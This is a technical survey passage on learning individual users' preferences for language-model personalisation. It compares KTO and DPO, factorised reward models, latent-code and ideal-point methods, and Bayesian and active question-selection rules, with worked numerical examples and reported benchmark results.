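In KTO's loss for accepted outputs, the inner expression looks like the threshold model, with r as the utility and z as the threshold. But z describes the model rather than the user, and it is the same for every example in a training batch. When a developer pools labels from many users, KTO doesn't correct for some users being stricter than others, because it has no per-user intercept. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that KTO's default settings resolve contradictory feedback in favour of the majority.

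The λ weights correct for unequal numbers of labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving acceptances between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of rejections. In the no-delay phase of the timing study, this would mean counting each acceptance 19 to 29 times as heavily as each rejection. Every rejection would still get the same weight, whether it reflected dislike or came before the developer had read anything.

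### How unpaired training compares with pairs

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the main judge. They made most of their yes/no labels by splitting comparisons, marking each winner as desirable and each loser as undesirable. To check that KTO's performance didn't depend on having both outputs from a pair, they also kept only one output per request, which removed 72 percent of the data in one test. KTO then won 63 percent of comparisons with the dataset's reference answers, against 60 percent for DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

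Later studies disagree about whether KTO or DPO works better. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that KTO gained only about half as much as DPO on one standard set of human comparisons. The paper also proposed a loss that amounts to fitting the threshold model directly, with the threshold set halfway between the average r of accepted outputs and that of rejected outputs. This loss performed about as well as DPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports a controlled comparison on school mathematics. KTO scored 51.2 percent and DPO 49.1 percent on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but on one with 7 billion, KTO scored 80.2 percent and DPO 83.9 percent. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found no consistent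 winner when models moved to a new kind of task. *Bathys* (2026) reports that KTO worked better for training search agents, although the two methods used differently constructed examples.

Discarding the pairing therefore seems to do little harm when the labels are clean. These experiments took their labels from split comparisons, quality scores or automatic checks, so they don't test how well KTO works on a distracted developer's rejections.

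Another problem with real labels is that they can partly reflect the type of request. Jung and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes well but codes badly, so its thumbs-ups come mostly from writing requests and its thumbs-downs mostly from coding requests. Their method gives more weight to thumbs-downs on the kinds of request that usually get thumbs-ups.

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted this kind of training to one user at a time, treating texts the user had written as accepted and other people's texts as rejected. A naive version of this method penalises features that the user's writing shares with everyone else's. For example, two journalists' headlines differ in style, but both are grammatical and fit the story, and the model shouldn't learn to avoid those shared qualities.

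Their correction treats other people's texts as a mixture of texts the user would have been happy with, a fraction α, and texts the user would not. Penalizing the first group is a mistake, so the method estimates that group's share of the total penalty from the user's own texts and subtracts it. Measured by word overlap, the resulting models matched users' real headlines, reviews and other writing more closely than KTO and the other alternatives did. No user accepted or rejected anything in these experiments, but ignored suggestions are a similar mixture of outputs the user disliked and outputs the user never read. The same subtraction might work for them if a system could estimate how many went unread.

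## How a user's preferences are represented

Choices and acceptances both depend on utilities. To estimate utilities for outputs the user hasn't seen, a system needs a rule that computes the utility of any output from a few numbers about the user, instead of storing a separate utility for every output. Those numbers are the user's preference vector, and the preference space is the set of all vectors the system allows. If the only numbers are a taste for length and a taste for formality, the space is a plane and each user is a point on it.

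Learning the dimensions of the space, meaning the ways in which people's tastes differ, requires choices from many users. Developers normally do this in advance. The system can then locate a single user within the space from that user's answers alone.

### Weights on named attributes

A developer can skip the first kind of learning by listing the attributes by hand. The utility of output y for request x is then a weighted sum:

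$$u_i(x,y) = w_{i1}\,a_1(x,y) + w_{i2}\,a_2(x,y) + \dots$$

Here $a_1$, $a_2$ and so on are the output's scores on the attributes, and the w's are the weights that user i puts on them. Suppose the attributes are brevity and formality, each scored from −1 to 1, and a user weights them 2 and −1. A short casual answer has a utility of 3 and a short formal one has 1, so with b = 1 this user picks the casual one 88 percent of the time.

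Weights like these are easy to read, and a user could correct them directly. But they can't describe a user who cares about something that isn't on the list. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) studied how hard the list is to write. In the study, 20 people judged the same 600 pairs of app screens generated by language models. On average, two people agreed on the better screen only 62 percent of the time. Thirteen of them explained their choices on the 106 pairs that had divided the group most evenly, and four considerations kept coming up: imagery, readability versus visual polish, simplicity versus completeness, and light versus dark colours.

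Some people never mentioned some of these four dimensions, and what people mentioned depended on the screen, with readability more likely to come up for a reading app. Peng and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 turn eight of a person's choices into a written guide to that person's taste on these dimensions, then use the guide to predict other choices. The model was right 58.0 percent of the time with the guide and 56.8 percent without it. This is only a rough test of named attributes, because a language model interpreted the guide and nobody fitted any weights. AMPLe, a method Peng and colleagues describe, estimates weights over predefined dimensions.

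### Weights on learned base rewards

The alternative is to learn the attributes from data. Shenfeld and colleagues call their version Personalization via Reward Factorization (PReF). It gives user i the reward

$$r_i(x,y) = \lambda_i^1\,\phi^1(x,y) + \dots + \lambda_i^J\,\phi^J(x,y)$$

The λs are the user's preference vector, and the φs are base rewards, which a neural network computes from the request and the output. The formula has the same form as the last one, but nobody decides beforehand what each φ measures. The difference between two outputs' rewards goes into the Bradley–Terry formula as usual.

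The training data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. A cell contains 1 if the user picked the first answer and 0 if the user picked the second. In one dataset, GPT-4o simulated 84 users, each with two traits, such as a liking for concise and humorous answers. With 100 pairs, the table has 8,400 cells. Eight base rewards describe the table with eight numbers per user and eight per pair, or 1,472 in total. This compression works only if tastes are related, so that someone who picks the concise answer in one pair tends to pick it in others.

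To find these numbers, PReF starts with singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a table into a sum of patterns, strongest first. Each pattern assigns one number to every user and one to every pair, and the product of the two is the pattern's contribution to their cell. A pattern about length would give positive numbers to users who like long answers and to pairs whose first answer is longer. PReF keeps the J strongest patterns as starting values. It trains the network to reproduce the pairs' numbers from their text, so that the network can also score answers outside the table. PReF then adjusts the network and the preference vectors together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry (maximum likelihood).

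Neither method is enough alone. SVD treats the ones and zeros as noisy measurements of probabilities and ignores the choice model. Maximum likelihood uses the choice model, but it has to estimate two sets of unknowns that are multiplied together, so it can get stuck at a poor solution, depending on its starting values. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random values instead of the SVD values, results varied much more between training runs, especially for new users.

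Even perfect data wouldn't determine the factors uniquely. Suppose a user's weights are 3 and 1 and an answer's base rewards are 2 and 4, which gives a reward of 10. Now replace the two base rewards with their sum and their difference, 6 and −2, and change the weights to 2 and 1. The reward is still 10, and the same substitution works for every user and every answer. In matrix form, with Λ holding the users' vectors and Φ the pairs' numbers,

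$$\Lambda^\top \Phi = (\Lambda^\top R^{-1})(R\,\Phi)$$

for any invertible matrix R. Choices therefore can't show whether the dimensions are "really" length and formality or some blend of the two. Predictions don't suffer, but it's a mistake to read a single learned weight as a taste for one particular thing.

Doubling every weight and halving every base reward also leaves the user's reward unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues found that either the weights or the base rewards tended to grow very large in training, which hurt performance. To discourage extreme values, they added L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and training became more consistent. The penalty doesn't select one set of axes, because rotating the axes leaves the sum of squares unchanged. To interpret the dimensions, they took the directions along which answers varied most and had GPT-4 describe the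 answers at each end. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal", which is close to one of the traits they had built in.

For a new user, PReF keeps the base rewards fixed and fits only the weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression with a single best solution. The same penalty pulls the weights towards zero when there are few answers. A user with zero weights is indifferent between all outputs, so PReF starts from indifference, whereas the tutoring system described earlier starts from the distribution of past students.

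The table also requires many users to judge the same pairs. Few datasets meet this requirement, and PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, doesn't. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o to simulate PRISM's participants from their profiles, with 50 simulated judgments per pair. The resulting base rewards reflect GPT-4o's predictions of how these people differ.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing reward model's internal description of each answer, a list of 4,096 numbers, and learns to convert it into a few base rewards. Choices about different answers can then help it learn the same base rewards. Each user is represented by a set of weights on the base rewards, which can't be negative and must sum to one. These constraints fix the scale but limit which preferences the method can represent. If one base reward favours jokes and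 no other opposes them, the method can treat a user as indifferent to jokes but not as disliking them.

They tested the method on choices by real people. Given about four answers from each of 643 new PRISM participants, it predicted 71 percent of their other choices, while a pooled reward model predicted 61 percent. The gain was smaller for annotators of Reddit summaries, even with 50 answers from each new annotator. The gain was 6.2 points when the training data included 100 choices from each earlier annotator, and 2.4 points when it included 150. PRISM's participants may differ from one another more than the annotators do. Still, a gain of ten points is surprisingly large, because four answers provide at most four bits of information.

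### A code inferred from the user's answers

In Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, a network called an encoder reads a user's answers and outputs a belief about a latent code z, a list of numbers with no preassigned meaning. A second network takes z and an output and returns the reward. It doesn't have to be a weighted sum, so z can affect the reward in any way the network can learn. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

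$$\log P(\text{choices} \mid z) - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{answers}) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

averaged over users and over codes drawn from the encoder's belief q. The first term rewards codes that help predict the user's choices. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and a standard normal prior, and κ sets how strongly it keeps the belief close to that prior.

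Once trained, the encoder infers a new user's preferences in one pass, without further fitting. It also tolerates some misclicks. VPL still predicted better than a pooled model when Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of their simulated users' answers, but only as well when they reversed half, which left no information in the answers.

Because comparisons don't determine the scale of utility, the reward network can produce large rewards for one code and small ones for another. This interferes with training a single policy for all codes. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced an output's raw reward with its average probability of beating other outputs, which always lies between 0 and 1. In a simulated navigation task, more of the resulting policies reached the user's preferred goal.

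A more serious problem is that the reward network can learn to predict choices without using the code. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested VPL on four types of simulated user, each of which preferred answers that GPT-4 scored higher on one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. In every setting, the encoder gave all users the same code, a failure called posterior collapse. With a 3-billion-parameter model, VPL's accuracy was 57.0 percent and the pooled model's was 57.1 percent. The reward network already receives the full request and answer, so it can predict many choices without the code, and the encoder can then reduce its penalty to zero by returning the prior for every user.

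A code can vary between users without being useful. With two types of user and the same model, most of the code's dimensions were active, but VPL scored 62.4 percent and the pooled model 62.2 percent. Poddar and colleagues had found a much larger advantage for VPL, 61.5 percent against 53.5 percent, using the older GPT-2 on a dataset with the same four types of user.

Kim and Kim reduce the problem by inventing an opposite for each user, who makes the reverse choice on every pair. They penalize the encoder unless the means of the two users' codes have opposite signs, which discourages it from giving both the same code. Along with two changes to the networks, this raised accuracy on the four types to 61.6 percent.

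### Distance from an ideal point

A user who wants answers of about 200 words prefers them to both 100-word and 400-word answers. A single weight on length can't represent this preference, because it makes longer answers always better or always worse. A model can instead measure how far each answer is from the user's ideal, as the confidence-aware model described earlier does. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed this idea in 1950.

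Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, apply this to model outputs. A learned function f places each output in a space, and

$$P_i(\text{A over B}) = h\big(\lVert f(B) - f(a_i)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(A) - f(a_i)\rVert^2\big)$$

where $a_i$ is user i's ideal point and h is an S-shaped function such as the logistic. They don't let the ideal point lie just anywhere. It has to be a blend of K prototypes that all users share, with weights that aren't negative and sum to one. Locating a new user means finding those weights.

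This is closer to weighted base rewards than it looks. Writing c for the user's ideal point after the mapping f, the negative squared distance expands to

$$-\lVert f(y) - c\rVert^2 = 2\,c \cdot f(y) - \lVert f(y)\rVert^2 - \lVert c\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every output, so it cancels in a comparison. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the coordinates of f(y), plus one extra base reward that has the same weight for every user. In PAL's second version, the ideal point depends on the request and an angle replaces the distance. Bose and colleagues show that this version is also a special case of weighted base rewards.

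PAL's prototypes limit which users it can represent. If two prototypes represent preferred lengths of 100 and 400 words, blending them can represent any length in between, but the closest match for a user who wants 40 words is 100. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method won't generalise to users outside the region the prototypes enclose.

When Chen and colleagues simulated users from a few distinct groups, accuracy approached 100 percent once the number of prototypes matched the number of groups. In a separate simulation with few choices per user, several prototypes did worse than one. On the choices of real annotators of Reddit summaries, accuracy was 59.3 percent with one prototype, 59.7 with five and 59.5 with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gain to the data. The dataset's creators gave annotators strict criteria and kept only those who agreed with them well enough,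 so no method can gain much from personalisation on this data.

### A mixture of earlier users

Peng and colleagues dispense with abstract dimensions and describe a new user as a mixture of the people who judged their 600 pairs of screens. Everyone starts with equal weight, and each answer shifts weight towards earlier users who would probably have answered the same way. To predict a choice between two new screens, the system finds the 100 most visually similar pairs on record and computes

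$$s = \sum_j v_j \sum_d \pi(d)\, c_{d,j}$$

where $v_j$ is the similarity of recorded pair j, π(d) is the weight on earlier user d, and $c_{d,j}$ is that user's judgment of the pair, from −2 to 2. The sign of s gives the predicted choice. Suppose only one recorded pair matters, and the two earlier users who judged it have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the first rated it 2 and the second −1, then s is 1.4 and the system follows the first.

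The test treated each of the 20 people in turn as a new user. The method predicted 61.1 percent of the new user's choices with no answers from them, and 62.1 percent after eight answers. The best alternative, which fitted a new user's weights on learned visual factors, reached 59.8 percent after eight answers. The recorded judgments therefore made the method better than the alternatives, but locating the new user from their answers added only about one point.

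Twelve new people then compared finished screens. They preferred the mixture's selections in 60 percent of comparisons, and preferred those of a language model, which chose from the same candidates using each person's written profile, in 51 percent. The study didn't test the mixture with equal weights, so it doesn't show how much of this advantage came from the eight answers.

The method needs earlier users whose tastes cover those of new users, but all 20 earlier users had some background in interface design. The update rule treats each earlier user's weight as the probability that the new user has exactly the same tastes as that person. So if a new user's taste is an even blend of two earlier users' tastes, a long run of answers can still put nearly all the weight on one of them.

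### How many dimensions

More dimensions let a system distinguish more kinds of user, but each dimension adds a weight to estimate. Suppose a space has 20 dimensions and a user is equally likely to have a positive or negative weight on each. Learning just the signs takes 20 bits, and ten choices provide at most ten bits. A space with four dimensions describes users more crudely, but ten choices may be enough to estimate a user's weights.

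Shenfeld and colleagues tested different numbers of base rewards on their simulated PRISM users, with 40 answers from each user. Accuracy improved up to about six base rewards and then levelled off. The strengths of the patterns that SVD found in the training table levelled off at about the same number, so a developer may be able to choose the number of base rewards before any new user answers a question. Six isn't a general estimate of how many ways people differ, though, because GPT-4o may give its characters simpler tastes than real people have. A system that expects five answers from each user might also do better with fewer base rewards. Chen and colleagues saw the same trade-off, since new users had to make more comparisons with each added prototype.

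A good prior partly makes up for having few answers. The mixture of earlier users must set 19 or 20 weights from only eight answers, but it predicts reasonably well from the start because equal weights already give a sensible average of their preferences.

### PReF against the latent code and the ideal point

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL and PAL on the 84 characters played by GPT-4o, with characters left out of training as the new users.

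| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF (weighted base rewards) | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL (latent code) | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL (ideal point) | 56% | 59% | 61% |

It's unclear what these percentages measure. According to the paper's text, they are AUC, which measures how well the predicted rewards identify the answer a user prefers. According to the caption, they are win rates over the original model's responses. The baseline is 50 percent either way, which is the AUC of guessing and the win rate of responses only as good as the original model's.

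PReF and VPL perform about equally well after five answers, given margins of error of nearly two points, but PReF then does better as VPL plateaus. VPL's encoder summarises answers in a way that was fixed during training, whereas PReF refits the user's weights every time. Bose and colleagues also saw VPL plateau on other data. The test also suits PReF, because each simulated user has two traits whose effects a weighted sum can easily represent.

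PAL doesn't do poorly on every dataset. In Bose and colleagues' tests on real people, it predicted new users' choices slightly better than VPL, with 59.0 percent accuracy versus 58.2 on PRISM, and 63.8 versus 62.7 for the Reddit annotators with the larger training set. Neither method beat the pooled model in those two tests, but both did with the smaller Reddit training set. Both comparisons come from researchers proposing a competing method, and that method performed best in both.

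### Users outside the space

Suppose a system represents preferences using only length and formality, but a new user cares only about whether an answer contains a worked example. Answers with examples tend to be longer, so the user picks the longer answer in eight pairs out of ten. The system infers a preference for length and starts writing long answers, some without examples. More choices like these strengthen the inference, because the system has no dimension for worked examples, which would explain the choices better.

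If whether an answer included examples had nothing to do with its length or formality, the user's choices would look random to the system. The estimated weights would stay near zero, as they would for someone who doesn't care which answer appears. When Shenfeld and colleagues tried PReF on real people, some were close to indifferent between personalised answers and default ones. One explanation they offer is that their base rewards covered only a small set of attributes, so PReF may have had no way to improve on the default for some people.

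As with opposed camps, asking the same question twice can help distinguish the two cases. Consistent answers show that a dimension is missing but don't identify it. To find it, developers have to go back to the first kind of learning and refit the space with data from people who share the taste. Chen and colleagues suggest adding prototypes as new users arrive, but leave this to future work.

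## How each answer updates the estimate and selects the next question

After developers choose a preference space, the system has to estimate where each new user falls in it. It updates this estimate after every answer and uses it to choose the next question.

An example small enough to work by hand shows both steps. Suppose an assistant has three candidate answers to a user's request, with these scores:

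| Answer | Brevity | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 0 | 4 |
| Medium | 1 | 3 |
| Short | 2 | 0 |

The user puts weight w on brevity and 1 − w on detail. To keep the arithmetic short, w can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the assistant starts by treating these five values as equally likely. The noise parameter b is 2.

The assistant first shows the medium and long answers. The medium one is a point better on brevity and a point worse on detail, so its utility is higher by w − (1 − w), or 2w − 1. The user picks it. The assistant then shows the short and medium answers. The short one is a point better on brevity but three points worse on detail, so its utility is higher by w − 3(1 − w), or 4w − 3. The user picks the medium one again.

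After each answer, the system applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance that a user who fits that hypothesis would have given that answer, then rescales the results to sum to one.

| w | Belief at the start | Chance of picking medium over long | Belief after this answer | Chance of picking medium over short | Belief after both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
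| 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

After the first choice, the most likely hypothesis was that the user cares only about brevity. Such a user would pick the short answer over the medium one 88 percent of the time, but this user picked the medium one, which made that hypothesis unlikely. The average weight on brevity rose from 0.5 to 0.70 after the first choice and fell to 0.51 after the second.

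### Deleting hypotheses or down-weighting them

The calculation above uses the exact probability that Bradley–Terry gives to each answer. Two personalisation methods replace this probability with something cruder.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserAlign, which treats every answer as noise-free and deletes any hypothesis under which the user should have picked the other output. In the example, choosing medium over long deletes the weights 0 and 0.25, and choosing medium over short deletes 1. This leaves 0.5 and 0.75. A user with either weight would be indifferent between the outputs in one of the two pairs, which doesn't count as a contradiction. Under the full likelihood, the three deleted weights still have a combined probability of 38 percent.

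*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) presents an intermediate method called AMPLe. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by 1 − γ if the hypothesis agrees with the answer, by γ if it contradicts the answer, and by one half if it predicts no preference, where γ is below one half. With γ = 0, the rule deletes contradicted hypotheses, as UserAlign does. With γ = 0.2, the factor for agreement is four times the factor for contradiction, and no probability reaches zero.

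AMPLe's factors don't depend on how strongly a hypothesis disagrees with an answer. After the first answer in the example, the probabilities of weights 0 and 0.25 both fall to 0.08. Under Bradley–Terry, a user with a weight of 0.25 is more than twice as likely to have picked the medium answer as a user with a weight of 0, because the two answers are closer in utility for the first user. AMPLe loses this information, but it can run without a value for b.

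A real preference space has far too many positions to list in a table. Oh and colleagues instead sample it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which visits each region roughly in proportion to its probability under the current belief. The visited points then approximate the whole distribution. UserAlign needs to track only the boundaries of the remaining region, since each answer cuts the space along a flat surface and removes everything on one side.

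### What one mistaken answer does

Suppose the user's true weight on brevity is 0.25. Then choosing medium over long was a slip, which a user with this weight makes 27 percent of the time, but choosing medium over short was correct. The assistant asks about a third pair, in which the briefer answer is three points better on brevity and two points worse on detail. The user correctly picks the more detailed answer.

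| Update rule | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood, two answers | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Full likelihood, three answers | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Deletion, two answers | deleted | deleted | kept | kept | deleted |
| Deletion, three answers | deleted | deleted | deleted | deleted | deleted |
| Down-weighting (γ = 0.2), two answers | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
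| Down-weighting (γ = 0.2), three answers | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The full likelihood recovers after one more good answer and ranks the true weight first. Down-weighting also recovers, but it can't yet distinguish 0.25 from 0, because every answer so far has been consistent with both or with neither.

Deletion permanently removes the user's true weight the first time the user answers wrongly. After two answers, it has ruled out every weight except 0.5 and 0.75, and both are wrong. The third answer contradicts both, so no candidates remain. UserAlign then falls back on the single preference vector that best fits all the answers so far, which in this example is the true one. But with only one hypothesis left, further questions have nothing to distinguish, so UserAlign stops there by default, even if the fit is poor.

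Mistakes don't always show up this way. If later answers happen to fit a wrong hypothesis, deletion ends in a confident error with no warning. Pădurean and colleagues defend the noise-free assumption for short sessions about one task, where they expect people's preferences to be clear and stable. The assumption is harder to defend for data that an assistant collects in the background, which includes accidental clicks and responses to half-read suggestions.

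### How the ordinary update can fail to converge

Oh and colleagues argue that the full likelihood has a worse problem than noise, since it can lead to the wrong estimate of a user's preferences even when every answer is correct. In their proof, a user who never makes a mistake has a weight of 0.1 on one attribute and 0.9 on another. In all but one of the available pairs, one output is a point better on the first attribute and the two are equal on the second. Anyone who cares about the first attribute prefers that output, so the choice doesn't show how much they care.

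An update with b = 1 still treats this choice as evidence. Under the formula, someone with a weight of 0.1 would make the choice 52 percent of the time, and someone with a weight of 1 would make it 73 percent of the time, so every such answer moves the estimate towards 1. The answer to the one remaining pair moves the estimate the other way. One output in that pair is four points better on the first attribute, the other is one point better on the second, and the user picks the latter, which implies that the first weight is below 0.2. But if the system draws pairs at random from a large pool, it sees that pair too rarely to offset the other answers. The formula implies that a pool of 20 pairs is enough for the estimate to end up at 1.

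This happens because the update assumes a lot of noise, but the user is perfectly reliable. If the user's answers had b = 1, they would split about 52 to 48 on the uninformative-looking pairs, and that split would reveal the small weight. A wrong value of b would also do less harm if the weights could grow freely, because larger weights imply more reliable answers. In AMPLe the weights must sum to one, so the error distorts their relative sizes instead. The theorem shows that the problem is not Bayes' rule itself but the risk of fixing both the noise level and the scale of the weights in advance, when most developers don't know the noise level.

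AMPLe's update avoids this problem because an answer that every hypothesis predicts leaves the belief unchanged. In the same thought experiment, it settles on weights below 0.2, a range that contains the true weight and that these pairs can't narrow further. Oh and colleagues prove that AMPLe converges when the user's answers are noisy, provided γ is larger than the user's error rate on the hardest question in the pool. This condition is demanding, because that error rate is close to one half if any pair is nearly a tie. They tested the method's sensitivity to γ using values from 0.1 to 0.3 and a simulated user who never erred.

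### Splitting the belief evenly

A good question, like a good guess in a number-guessing game, should rule out half of the remaining possibilities. AMPLe applies this idea by choosing the pair whose two possible answers are closest to equally likely under the current belief.

This rule would have asked the two questions in the worked example. At the start, the predicted split between medium and long is exactly even. The table below lists questions the assistant could ask after the user's first answer. It adds a fourth candidate, a rambling response that scores −7 on brevity and 2 on detail, worse than the medium one on both. The spread is the standard deviation of the difference in utility due to the assistant's remaining uncertainty about w.

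| Possible second question | Chance of picking the first-named | Spread of the utility gap | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or long, again | 66% | 0.59 | 0.18 bits |
| Short or medium | 48% | 1.17 | 0.40 bits |
| Short or long | 58% | 1.76 | 0.58 bits |
| Medium or rambling | 99% | 2.05 | 0.02 bits |
| Medium or an exact copy of it | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |

If the assistant uses even splitting on only the three original answers, it asks the user to choose between short and medium. Over the whole table, it would ask the user to choose between the medium answer and its copy. That question is useless because the two have the same utility under every hypothesis, so every hypothesis predicts a 50 percent chance of either choice. Whichever one the user picks, Bayes' rule multiplies all five probabilities by one half, and rescaling returns the belief the assistant had before.

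An even prediction can therefore mean either that the hypotheses predict different answers, in which case the user's answer will help to choose between them, or that they all predict the user is equally likely to pick either option. Oh and colleagues remove pairs with identical attribute scores from their pool, but nearly identical pairs remain. Because AMPLe's factors ignore the size of the gap, its rule treats a pair that differs slightly the same as one that differs greatly.

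### Information gain

Information gain separates the two cases. It is the measure used earlier for the bits in a single choice, with the noise averaged over the current belief:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \sum_w \text{belief}(w)\, H(\text{answer} \mid w)$$

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For short against medium, the total uncertainty is 0.999 bits and noise accounts for 0.599, leaving 0.40. Asking about medium against long a second time gives 0.926 minus 0.747, or 0.18 bits. For the two copies, both terms are exactly 1, leaving 0.

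Comparing short against long gives the largest gain, though its predicted split is less even. The two answers are so different that most users would choose reliably between them, so noise obscures less of their preference. Short against long is also the better first question. It gives 0.64 bits of information, while medium against long, which even splitting would pick, gives 0.25.

These figures are averages over the possible answers. If the user had picked short over medium, the assistant would have assigned a 64 percent probability to a weight of 1, and its uncertainty about w would have dropped by 0.89 bits. The user picked medium instead, and the uncertainty rose by 0.05 bits because this answer conflicted with the previous one. A good question can leave a system less certain, and it should if the earlier certainty was premature.

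Calculating the gain for every possible pair is slow when the pool is large, so Canal, Massimino and colleagues developed two shortcuts in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*. The first takes the pair with the largest spread among those with an even predicted split. The second replaces the even split with the requirement that a user at the average of the current belief would be indifferent between the two items. Canal and colleagues prove that a larger spread guarantees more information for both kinds of question. A copy has no spread, so neither rule ever chooses one.

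Nadagouda and colleagues construct the best pair instead of searching for it. The two outputs in the pair lie on opposite sides of the current estimate of the user's ideal point, along the direction in which that estimate is least certain. They are a moderate distance apart, consistent with the confidence-aware model described earlier. When the system has to use existing outputs, it first shortlists real pairs that resemble the constructed one, then calculates the information gain only for those.

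### Choosing the most uncertain pair

PReF, whose base rewards an earlier section described, selects questions by their spread. For a candidate pair, Shenfeld and colleagues ask how wrong the current estimate of the utility gap could plausibly be. Their answer is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\phi^\top H^{-1} \phi} \qquad \text{with} \qquad H = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,\phi_s \phi_s^\top + \beta I$$

Here H is a matrix, not entropy. The vector φ is the difference between the two outputs' base rewards, $\phi_s$ is the same difference for an earlier pair s, and $p_s$ is the probability of one of that pair's outputs under the current estimate. The last term comes from the penalty that keeps the user's weights small.

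H records which directions in the preference space past questions have explored. Each past pair adds to H along its own direction, weighted by $p_s(1-p_s)$, so it adds more if its answer was hard to predict. The weight is 0.25 for an even prediction but only 0.02 for a prediction of 98 percent. The estimate is most uncertain in the direction where H is smallest. PReF then has the language model write two answers whose base rewards lie at opposite ends of that direction, so it doesn't need a suitable pair to exist already.

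A rule based only on spread also has a weakness, because it can select a question whose answer is nearly certain. With the rambling answer, how much better the medium answer is depends heavily on w, so the estimated gap is very uncertain. But the medium answer is almost certainly better, so asking yields only 0.02 bits. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) makes this criticism of several standard methods. If the whole range of plausible utility gaps lies above zero, it is already clear which output is better, however wide the range is.

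Their alternative subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the width of the uncertainty around it and asks about the pair with the largest result. They compare the two rules on d unrelated pairs, all with a utility gap of 1 except one with a small gap ε. The rule that considers only uncertainty keeps asking about every pair until it has settled the one with the small gap, which takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ answers. The new rule stops asking about each easy pair once it is settled and needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With ten pairs and a small gap of 0.1, ignoring constants, the first rule needs 1,000 answers and the new one needs 110.

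Zhao and Jun want a reward model that predicts the winner of every pair correctly. That aim is sensible when the model will be used to train a policy, but it suits a single user less well. Most of those 110 answers are about a pair that the user can barely tell apart, so a wrong prediction there would hardly matter to the user.

### Searching for the best answer

UserAlign avoids that expense by ignoring anything that doesn't affect which output the user should get. For each request, it generates a fixed pool of candidates and repeats the following steps:

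1. Find the preference vector that best fits the answers so far, and take the candidate with the highest utility under it as the current favourite.
2. For every other candidate, find the surviving hypothesis under which it beats the favourite by the most. The candidate with the largest such margin becomes the challenger.
3. If even that margin is below a chosen tolerance, stop and return the favourite. Otherwise, ask the user to compare the two.

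In the worked example, deletion left weights of 0.5 and 0.75. At 0.5, the medium answer ties with the long one and beats the short one. At 0.75, it ties with the short one and beats the long one. No other answer is better at either weight, so the assistant can return the medium answer after two questions without knowing which weight is right. A rule that maximises information would keep asking questions to find out.

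The drawback of this saving is that the assistant learns only as much about the user as one request requires. When the user asks for something else, the best choice from the next pool may depend on a distinction that the assistant left unresolved. Pădurean and colleagues treat each request separately and leave reusing earlier answers to future work.

All of these rules look only one question ahead, and planning further brought little in the tutoring benchmark.

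### Selected questions against random ones with simulated users

In tests with simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 pairs chosen by a selection rule gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random pairs. In their study with real people, all the volunteers answered questions under the same procedure, so that study doesn't show whether selection helped.

Canal and colleagues simulated searches through a collection of 10,000 food items, with 40 questions per search. Both of their shortcuts located the user more accurately than random questions did, and about as accurately as the full calculation of information gain. This held when the noise in the simulated answers followed a different distribution from the one the method assumed.

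Oh and colleagues' experiments with AMPLe separate the effect of the update from the effect of selection by testing each update with both random and selected questions. The tasks included chat answers scored for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and summaries scored on three other attributes. A formula with fixed weights simulated the user's answers. In the noisy version of the summary task, about 23 percent of these answers were wrong. The table shows how often the resulting estimate predicted the wrong preference in that version.

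| Update and questions | 10 answers | 20 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random | 14.1% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
| Ordinary, selected | 24.3% | 25.7% | 6.4% |
| AMPLe's, random | 21.8% | 11.6% | 8.3% |
| AMPLe's, selected | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2.8% |

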